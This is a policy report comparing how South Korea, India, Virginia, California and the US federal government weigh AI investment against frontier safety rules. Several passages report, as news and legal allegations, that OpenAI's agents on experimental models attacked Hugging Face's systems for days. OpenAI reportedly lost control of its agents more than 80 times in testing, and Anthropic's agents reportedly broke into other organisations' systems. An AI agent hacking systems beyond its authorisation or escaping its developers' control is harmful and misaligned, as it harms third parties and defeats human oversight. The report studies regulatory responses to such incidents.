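### Too cheap to be a test?

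The law has not visibly deterred investment, but it gives investors very little reason to stay away. The maximum fine is less than 1/200,000 of the cost of the Ulsan data centre. Compliance could cost more than the fine, and a large company would also worry about its reputation, but these burdens are far smaller than the loss from giving up a good site.

Higher fines alone wouldn't make Korea a good test either. The safety duties govern access to the Korean market, so a stricter law would be more likely to delay products there than to stop construction in Ulsan.

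South Korea's experience is evidence against one version of the investment argument, that any binding AI law drives investors away by marking a country as hostile. Six months after the law passed, SK and AWS announced a project worth about $5 billion. A government can probably create a legal basis for regulating frontier models without losing its data centres if it is willing to start with light requirements.

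It is less clear what the government gains by starting gently. The ministry now has powers, guidelines and staff who answer companies' questions, which would help it enforce the law if it chose to. But the businesses that benefit from the grace period have already organised to prolong it. The next decision, whether to start fining companies in 2027, will show more about the government's intentions than the law's first year did.

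Meanwhile Korea has competed for data centres by easing its grid and planning rules. *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차…“AI 3강 도약* (강, 2026) describes a special law, adopted in June 2026, that handles permits through a single office, sets time limits for decisions and exempts some projects outside the Seoul region from an assessment of their effect on the grid. By November, some in the industry hoped to gain from tighter data centre rules in the United States and Europe, according to *美·유럽 규제에 막힌 AIDC…한국, 반사이익 잡을까* (이, 2026), although residents of one Seoul neighbourhood were fighting a data centre there. Because Korea's grid and planning rules apply only to data centres built in the country, easing them gives investors a reason to build there.

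### Memory chips as leverage

Korea also supplies high-bandwidth memory, which AI companies can't easily buy elsewhere. AI processors need these stacks of memory chips to receive data quickly enough to stay busy. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. OpenAI went to Seoul in October 2025 largely to secure memory, and its letters of intent covered both chip supply and possible data centres in Korea.

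A state that controls a scarce input can threaten to withhold it or offer investors better access to it. Korea's government has the legal power to restrict chip exports, but a threat to do so over AI safety would be hard to believe. Chips are the country's largest export, so restricting them would hurt Korea immediately, and both manufacturers depend on American customers and equipment. A shortage would also harm AI companies that had obeyed Korea's rules.

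Korea was on the other side of such a dispute in 2019, when Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing and looked for other suppliers, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Korean memory would be much harder to replace, since a new factory takes years to build, but a threat to restrict exports would give every customer a reason to help Micron or a Chinese manufacturer expand.

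Offering access is more practical. SK presents Ulsan as a site where one business group can supply the power, construction and chips. If that makes Korea worth more to AWS than the next-best country, the government can impose stricter rules before AWS would consider leaving. The advantage is limited because manufacturers ship memory worldwide, and a data centre doesn't have to be near the factory. Samsung and SK, rather than the government, also control the chips, and they want good relations with the same AI companies that the ministry would have to regulate.

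Domestic AI models give the government a different kind of protection. In 2025 it chose five teams, including Naver, LG and SK Telecom, to develop Korean models with public support. If an American developer withheld a model over a safety rule, Korean businesses could use a domestic one, even if it was weaker. British ministers, who feared losing access to frontier models, have no comparable alternative. But a government that pays for its own models also becomes less eager to regulate them, and SK Telecom develops models, builds data centres and is a sister company of SK Hynix.

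## India: data-centre pledges, tax relief and voluntary AI guidelines

India decided it didn't need a binding AI law, while South Korea was softening its own. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published voluntary guidelines on 5 November 2025. In the two months around that date, Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced more than $67 billion of investment in India, and Amazon added $13 billion in 2026.

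### What the three companies pledged

| Company | Pledge | Period | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | An AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam, with power and fibre-optic links |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, including in Hyderabad, plus training and running costs |
| Amazon, December 2025 | More than $35 billion | To 2030 | All its businesses in India |
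| Amazon, 2026 | $13 billion | To 2030 | AI and cloud infrastructure in Mumbai and Hyderabad |

Of this total of about $80 billion, only Google's pledge and Amazon's second one, together worth $28 billion, are clearly for data centres and the systems around them. Adding Microsoft's whole pledge would bring that to $45.5 billion, but Microsoft doesn't plan to spend all of it on infrastructure. Amazon's first pledge also funds its online shop. Amazon says it had already invested nearly $40 billion in India, but that figure includes employees' pay (Amazon, 2025).

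The reported size of Google's investment in Andhra Pradesh more than doubled without a clear increase in computing capacity, though the plans may have expanded. Reuters' *Google to invest $6 billion in southern India data centre, sources say* cited government sources who described a 1-gigawatt data centre costing $6 billion, including $2 billion for renewable energy. The state then approved a $10 billion project. A week later the figure was $15 billion, for a "gigawatt-scale" campus with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel as partners, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Lines Up $15 Billion AI Data Hub with Adani, Airtel*. At British building costs, a gigawatt site would use up most of the $15 billion before any spending on chips, so Google has yet to decide on its largest expense.

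India had about 1,280 megawatts of cloud data centre capacity in early 2026, according to industry estimates in a government paper, the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). Google's campus would add more than three quarters of that. The paper lists nearly $70 billion of data centre investment already under way and another $90 billion that companies had only announced, but doesn't break down either sum by company. Microsoft said its new Hyderabad data centres would open in mid-2026.

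### Tax relief until 2047

On 1 February 2026 the central government offered foreign cloud companies a 21-year tax holiday. If a company serves customers around the world from a data centre in India, India won't tax its income from those customers until 2047. The company must buy the data centre services from an Indian firm, which can be its own subsidiary, and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Both Indian firms pay tax as usual. A subsidiary that spends $100 million running the data centre can declare a profit of $15 million, and the tax authorities will generally accept it without a detailed check.

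The government argued mainly that investors need certainty because data centres cost a lot upfront and take years to pay off. Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) says the aim is to make large projects "less exposed to sudden tax changes". Investors fear such changes because of the obsolescing bargain, in which they lose leverage over the state once they have built. A later parliament could still repeal the exemption, but this would damage India's reputation with other investors.

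The tax holiday may cost India little. If a company would otherwise have served its German customers from Singapore, India would not have collected the tax anyway. But this also means India is competing for the business that can most easily go elsewhere. A safety rule that applies based on where a data centre is located could drive some of that business away.

Other countries' policies clearly influenced the decision. The government's paper cites President Trump's order on faster permits and Chinese companies' building plans as signs of growing competition. This is good evidence that governments react to each other's inducements, but the inducements described in the paper are money, land and permits, not weaker safety rules.

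Andhra Pradesh gave Google a separate package worth 22,000 crore rupees, or about $2.5 billion, according to Deccan Herald's *Andhra Pradesh bags $15 bn Google project with Rs 22k cr goodies*. That is about a sixth of the announced investment, compared with almost a third in Wisconsin's original offer to Foxconn. The state had a particular reason to bid high, since it lost its technology centre, Hyderabad, when Telangana became a separate state in 2014. Microsoft and Amazon are now expanding in Hyderabad. Google's undersea cables favour a coastal site, which rules out inland Hyderabad but not Chennai or Mumbai. Knowing the best rival offer would help to show whether Andhra Pradesh paid more than it needed to.

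Like France within the EU, an Indian state can't exempt investors from AI rules set at a higher level, so it has to compete for investment with things it controls, such as land and state taxes.

### Why the guidelines rejected a new law

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) concluded that a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage", arguing that existing laws already cover many of the risks. For example, criminal law applies to someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, and data protection law applies to training on personal data without consent. The guidelines also sought to avoid burdening a young industry and acknowledged that India's regulators have limited capacity.

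Its main argument was that wide use of AI would aid development by raising productivity, creating jobs and offering services in their own languages to people whom other technology has left out. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means preferring responsible innovation to caution, all else being equal.

The guidelines list loss of control over AI systems and attacks on critical infrastructure among the risks, and recommend human oversight in sensitive sectors. They also propose a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report to it voluntarily and without fear of penalties. Regulators could later make some voluntary measures compulsory.

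The committee wants evidence of harm in India before it recommends binding rules, but it relies on companies to volunteer much of that evidence. Australia learned of the breach of its Medicare portal almost three months late, from the company responsible. A country that relies on voluntary reports may conclude that it has few incidents when companies just aren't reporting them. The government's own summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledges that voluntary frameworks can't be enforced.

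In the guidelines, the committee also recommended special schemes to attract investment at every level of the AI industry, and favoured changing copyright law so that developers could train models on published work. (In July 2026 the Delhi High Court partly allowed this under existing law when it found, at a preliminary stage, that OpenAI's storage of a news agency's articles for training was fair dealing.) But the committee presented light regulation as good for Indian users and developers, not as something foreign investors had asked for in return for data centres.

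India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, the same month as the tax announcement. CEPA points out that the summit's declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", which appear repeatedly in the 2023 declaration from Britain's summit. It says only that "potential security aspects remain important". The host has some influence over the wording, but India also had to satisfy China, Russia and the United States, and the United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement. The wording is therefore weak evidence of what India would do to please investors.

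### Did the pledges shape the guidelines?

MeitY published the guidelines a month before Microsoft and Amazon announced their pledges in December 2025, so those announcements can't have caused the guidelines. Google's announcement came three weeks before the guidelines, but work on them had begun long before. An advisory group set up a committee on AI governance in 2023, and MeitY published the committee's draft in January 2025. The draft received more than 2,500 responses, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

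The timing doesn't completely rule out influence from the pledges. A new committee formed in July 2025 changed the draft significantly, and its members may have known that Google was negotiating with Andhra Pradesh. On 19 December, soon after the Microsoft and Amazon announcements, the government told the upper house of parliament that it saw no need for a single AI law. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, also said that "under no circumstances do we want to get in the way of innovation" (quoted in Rediff's *AI Regulation*). But he was defending a position that the government already held. The pledges may have made the government more confident in that position, and the companies may have liked it.

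An earlier reversal shows that industry opposition could move the government without a new pledge. In March 2024 MeitY told AI companies that they needed its permission to release "unreliable" models. This was the closest India has come to requiring approval before release, one of the strictest kinds of safety rule. The ministry dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after an industry backlash, according to *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026).

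The word "unreliable" could describe any language model, so the advisory was a poor rule and the ministry had good reasons to withdraw it besides fear of losing investment. The ministry had also issued it without a vote in parliament, and Pattanaik argues that such rules are as easy to reverse as to issue. The episode suggests that companies could defeat a demanding rule in India just by complaining, at least when the rule was badly drafted and nobody had to repeal a law.

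### The government changes its mind

India's first binding rules specifically for AI took effect on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the government announced the tax holiday. They require online platforms to label deepfakes, according to Pattanaik. DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan* reports that platforms must also remove deepfakes within three hours if a court or competent authority orders it. The rules apply only to intermediaries, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes, and don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

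The duty is still relevant to the pledges because it applies to YouTube, one of Google's largest services. The government imposed this costly duty four months after Google promised India $15 billion. Like Australia's energy duties, though, it has benefits that voters can see.

The central bank went further in June, when it gave banks until the end of the month to report gaps in their defences against cyberattacks that use frontier AI. That duty falls on banks, not on the developers of the models. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, adds that the central bank's draft guidance on model risk would cover models that banks buy from outside suppliers. A developer that wanted to sell to Indian banks might then have to give them evidence about its model.

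On 11 June the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed an AI law after all. Krishnan agreed in early July. According to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, he said new rules under existing laws had dealt with the first concerns, such as deepfakes, but newer threats might need a new law. Later that month, officials were reportedly studying limits on what AI agents can do on their own and who should be liable for a model's mistakes. Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026) stresses that no draft bill accompanied these ideas.

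Vaishnaw did not give a clear reason for the change. Judging by the central bank's warning, it may have come from concern about what the newest models could do to banks' computer systems. The change began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack can't have started it.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he said the most important subject would be "safety related to AI use", but that industry had to take primary responsibility for the risks. Two weeks later he said AI's risks now justified a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. The paper had not appeared by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments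 in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

By early December 2026, India had not adopted or proposed a binding safety duty for frontier developers, but its position had moved towards regulation after the pledges, contrary to the regulatory chill hypothesis. However, a minister risks very little by promising to consult, and companies have no reason to threaten anything until they see a draft.

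### Does waiting weaken India's position?

MeitY accepts that a few global companies control most of the world's AI computing power, data and models. The argument against waiting to legislate is that Indian businesses and public services will depend more on those companies each year, so India would lose more if one withdrew. A law would therefore be harder to pass in 2030 than in 2026, even if it cost the developer the same. Foreign-owned data centres in Hyderabad don't remove this risk, just as having such centres in Britain wouldn't remove it there.

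India is trying to reduce its dependence. By August 2025 it was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices, about a seventh of the 260,000 Nvidia agreed to supply to South Korea. It has also selected 20 proposals for Indian AI models.

The companies also depend on India, however. The country has more than 1.4 billion people, and *Microsoft Doubles Down on India* (Priyadarshini, 2025) lists its huge number of internet users and developers among the reasons for the companies' interest. Many of those users pay little or nothing for AI, so the market is worth less to a developer today than India's population suggests. But a company that left would also give up its expected growth there to competitors.

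The government already uses this leverage. In the summer of 2026 it asked Meta to hold back WhatsApp's new optional usernames in India because it feared criminals would exploit them. It gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to regulatory action. Nadkarni reports that this raised the question of whether the ministry was in effect approving products before launch, roughly what it had tried and failed to do for AI models in 2024.

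India has the most leverage over companies that have something to lose there. Krishnan complained in July that many providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, refuse to register and instead serve Indians from abroad. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could not easily do the same once they had built data centres in India, so those investments may make an Indian AI law easier to enforce.

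## Virginia and California: a vetoed AI bill and a frontier AI law

Virginia and California already have much of what other governments are bidding for. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, and California has many of the leading AI developers, along with their staff and investors. Each state's governor has vetoed an AI bill. California's governor signed a narrower law a year after the veto, and in November 2026 the state sued OpenAI.

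### What Virginia pays for its data centres

Virginia has more than 660 data centres, most of them in Loudoun and Prince William counties, near Washington, according to WYDaily (2025). Since 2010 the state has let their owners buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. In return, as Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) explains, a company generally has to create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million, which works out at $3 million per job.

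The exemption has cost far more than legislators expected. When they renewed it in 2016, they thought it would cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year. The estimate for 2025 is $1.9 billion, about 34 times as much, and five companies have received 82% of the benefit. These figures come from The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group that would rather spend the money on local communities.

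Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, counted $2.7 billion in sales tax lost to the exemption between the 2015 and 2024 fiscal years, or 53% of the state's spending on business incentives. The exemption cost $1 billion in 2024 alone (JoJack, 2025, *JLARC*). The true total is probably higher because the state changed how it kept its records.

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* found that data centres help the state's economy mostly during construction. For every dollar of tax the state gives up through the exemption, it gets back 48 cents in revenue, compared with an average of 41 cents for its other incentives. (The figures are JLARC's, as quoted in *Primary documents*, an online compilation.) At that rate, the state lost about $520 million on the exemption in 2024.

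The counties do much better because they collect property tax on the buildings and equipment. In some of them, data centres provide as much as 31% of local tax revenue. Those counties have a strong reason to accommodate the industry, but they don't write AI laws.

The state itself has less reason to worry about losing the next project, so it is in a strong position to regulate data centres. JLARC expects demand for electricity to double within ten years if nothing limits it, mainly because of data centres. One option it gave legislators was to slow the industry's growth by letting the exemption expire in 2035, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC study on data centers highlights positive impacts to Virginia economy*.

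### The veto of HB 2094

House Bill 2094, which the Virginia legislature narrowly passed in February 2025, would have regulated AI that helps make important decisions about people. *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) lists employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance among the areas it covered. Developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of these "high-risk" systems and try to prevent unlawful discrimination. According to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, companies using the systems would have needed a risk-management plan or would have had to follow a recognised industry framework. The state's attorney general could have sought civil penalties from those that didn't comply.

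The bill addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risk. The veto is therefore evidence of how a state with many data centres treats AI regulation in general, but not of how it would treat frontier safety rules.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. He objected that "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" would undermine the state's economic growth (Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*). He put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million and argued that this could deter new businesses from investing in Virginia (National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill*, 2025).

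Few governments have cited investment so openly as a reason for rejecting an AI rule. But Youngkin was mostly concerned about start-ups and small companies. Data centre owners had little to fear from the bill, because its duties fell on companies that developed or used high-risk systems, wherever those systems ran. Even the developers' $30 million is small compared with the $1 billion a year that Virginia was already giving data centre companies.

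The title of a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, *Veto means no new AI regulation for the data center capital*, links the veto to Virginia's data centres, but no known threat or pledge connects them. The largest pledge of Youngkin's term, Amazon's plan to spend $35 billion on data centres in Virginia by 2040, dates from January 2023, two years before the bill passed.

Party politics is a simpler explanation. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia governor vetoes high risk AI bill* points out that the veto matched the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation and the general position of Republican leaders. Colorado's Democratic governor had signed a similar law in 2024, and lawyers considered Virginia's version friendlier to business. Youngkin would probably have vetoed the bill even if Virginia had no data centres.

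### SB 1047 and the warnings that companies would leave

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a frontier AI safety bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold that South Korea later chose.

The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they controlled. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers, and companies that rented computing power to them would also have had duties.

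The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener that August, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, warned that the law would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities elsewhere. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and been wrong.

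Wiener was right about companies that wanted to keep their Californian customers. Kwon's argument was stronger for people who had not yet founded a company, since they could choose where to start one. But the bill covered only models that were very expensive to train, so a new company would not have had to comply for some time, if ever.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He argued that it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions while missing small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on more evidence, although he accepted that California might have to regulate alone and could not wait for a catastrophe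 before acting.

Newsom began his argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. He did not claim that companies would leave. These remarks show he had the industry's importance in mind, as Lindblom's theory would predict, but he would have mentioned it even if his objections to the bill were sincere.

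Wiener found the objections inconsistent, because Newsom faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. If Newsom believed that the bill missed dangerous small models, he could have asked the legislature to cover them. He also faced political pressure from his own party, since Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill.

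### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on regulating frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that September.

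| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Other test of size | Model cost over $100 million to train | Most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Required | Required, and developers must publish it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden | No ban |
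| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included, but for fewer employees |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

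SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions and follow them, but mostly lets them choose those precautions. Its top penalty is 50 times South Korea's but at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer it covers. SB 1047's penalty for a first violation would have been at least ten times SB 53's top penalty for a model whose training computation cost $100 million.

Companies took different positions. Anthropic had said in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy the state's requirements by following federal or European ones. Meta set up a political fund in August 2025 to support Californian candidates who favoured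 light regulation, which shows that a company can pressure a state without threatening to leave it.

The narrower law, SB 53, did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One likely reason is that SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting in ways that no user had asked for, if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm, so it might well have required OpenAI to report the attack within three days.

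A month later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company may have changed its mind, or it may have hoped to influence an amendment it could no longer prevent. Either way, it was hard for OpenAI to argue after the attack that a slightly stricter SB 53 would drive it out of the state.

### Was the weaker law a bargain?

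Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 and that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions. His later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), describes late amendments that limited which employees could claim protection.

Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits in early September 2025. Technology companies had often opposed such audits, and the rest of the bill went ahead, which suggests that lobbying led to the removal.

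However, there is little sign that lobbyists won these changes by threatening to move investment. The most direct constraint on Wiener was Governor Newsom, who had already vetoed one of his bills. Wiener therefore had good reason to stay close to what Newsom's experts recommended. Most of the large cuts, including the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models and the shutdown requirement, follow from his choice to do so.

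SB 53 was therefore a bargain between Wiener and Newsom, and companies lobbied both. The industry's size probably helped its lobbyists get listened to, but they couldn't block the law, which the state passed despite OpenAI's opposition.

California has also made it harder for developers to avoid such rules by moving elsewhere in the United States. By October 2026 New York and Illinois had passed their own frontier laws, which also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer's best chance of avoiding all three laws may be that federal attempts to override state AI laws succeed, which would spare it the cost of moving.

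### OpenAI's talk of leaving

The clearest report that a company might leave California concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not a safety law. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company in which investors could own shares. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to review the plan because he supervises charitable assets in the state. About $19 billion of funding depended on the outcome.

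In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline, *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025). The report came out a few days after legislators weakened SB 53, so it can't have caused those amendments, although some legislators may have heard rumours earlier.

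Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to avoid the review, because Bonta's authority also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI would still have done both. The threat, if anyone meant it seriously, was to punish California by taking away jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI also needed a quick decision more than Bonta did, because the delay put its funding at risk.

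They reached an agreement seven weeks later. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state and Bonta agreed not to object to the new structure. Bonta publicly described this as a commitment by OpenAI to "remain right here in California".

The memorandum's promise to stay is weaker than that, because it is subject to the legal duties of OpenAI's boards, which could decide that the company's mission required a move. OpenAI would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it relocated, but he would have no right to stop it. Still, the memorandum is firmer than most investment pledges, since a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it and neither side can end it alone.

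Bonta also got commitments on safety. A committee of the nonprofit can order the company to halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. SB 53, which Newsom had signed a month earlier, did not require either commitment.

The state used something OpenAI badly wanted as leverage to secure commitments about the company's models. Data centre permits in the other cases have not yet secured such commitments. However, the commitments depend on OpenAI's own committee, and critics doubted that the safeguards were enough to keep the nonprofit independent (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)).

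### People and buildings

OpenAI's principal place of business was still San Francisco in June 2026, nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* in a separate lawsuit. No leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters out of California because of the law.

Developers have put much of their new computing power in other states, but they were doing so before SB 53. OpenAI's first Stargate data centre is in Abilene, Texas. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres, starting in Texas and New York. SB 53 applies to both companies wherever they build, so cheap land and available electricity explain these choices better than the law does. Developers have kept many of their researchers in California but placed their chips elsewhere, so the state had few of these projects to lose.

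In the memorandum, OpenAI attributes much of its growth to California and the "talent and ideas" there. The claim is plausible, although OpenAI was seeking the attorney general's approval and had good reason to flatter the state. If a laboratory with 2,000 researchers moved to Texas and a quarter of them refused to go, it would lose 500 people. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so many of those who stayed could start work at a rival nearby.

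This ties a laboratory to its location in a way that a data centre's costs do not. A data centre's owner can build the next one in another state, but a laboratory that wants to hire another hundred experienced researchers will probably find more of them in the San Francisco area than anywhere else. The laboratory's growth therefore continues to depend on California, so the state keeps its bargaining power for longer.

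A talent cluster is more likely to keep a company's researchers in a state than its legal headquarters. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023 because it still wanted Californian engineers. OpenAI could similarly move its legal headquarters and keep researchers in California. The state would lose some prestige and perhaps some tax revenue, but a law that applied to companies doing business or employing researchers there would still cover OpenAI.

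The cluster could also weaken gradually. Developers have offices in cities such as New York and London, and they could hire more people there each year without announcing a departure. If several companies moved together, researchers would have less reason to stay. California therefore has a greater advantage over each company than over the whole industry.

The state depends on the companies too. OpenAI says it contributes more than $1 billion a year to California's economy, a tiny part of the total of about $4 trillion. The 32 companies that Newsom counted matter far more as a group, especially because California relies heavily on income tax from high earners. He therefore had little to fear from one company leaving, but good reason to avoid offending the whole industry.

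### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

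According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

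The 2025 memorandum did not protect OpenAI from the lawsuit that Bonta filed about 13 months later. By its own terms, the memorandum has no effect on any other case, so the company's promise to stay in California secured only the approval of its restructuring.

The case is based on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. These laws let the state act where its AI law is too narrow, but the process is slow and uncertain. A judge will have to decide whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance, a legal concept much older than computers. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A wider reporting duty in SB 53 would have given him some of the facts without going to court.

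A state doesn't have to host a company to sue it. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT, a product their residents use. Bonta's case, however, concerns agents that attacked Hugging Face while running on experimental models OpenAI had not released. California can reach the internal testing that market-access rules tend to miss, because the company is based there and a court could order its managers to change or stop the tests.

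This power depends partly on where a company does its research, so it gives developers a better reason to leave California than SB 53 does. If a court imposed strict limits on testing in the state, OpenAI might save money by moving that work elsewhere, although it would risk losing some of the people who do it. OpenAI has not publicly threatened to move the work.

The attack has also reopened the argument over what California's law should require. On 7 December legislators introduced several new AI bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in the blog post *RTFB*. AB 1, which the speaker of the state Assembly supports, would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research and require them to spend a minimum amount on safety and security. The bill could eventually limit how fast their models improve.

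Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign these bills if they pass. Companies could accept AB 1 fairly easily, but SB 27 would restrict their main business. If SB 27 applied only to research in California, it would give developers a stronger reason to move than SB 1047 did.

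## The United States government: a voluntary safety accord and pressure on other governments' rules

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, and the federal government bargains on their behalf when other governments tax or regulate them. It had placed no binding safety duties on frontier developers by early December 2026. It has repeatedly threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules, though hardly ever over rules about AI safety.

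### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

Under the accord, each company promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The companies also said they would try to stop their models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,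 back data centre expansion* (2026).

The companies largely wrote these terms themselves. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the leaders had drafted the list of principles. The published terms don't require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report incidents to the government or withdraw a model when told to. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its commitments.

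Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. For now, a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. A state might also be able to sue a company that falsely advertised its compliance, because consumer protection laws forbid misleading the public. California is already making such a claim about OpenAI's safety precautions.

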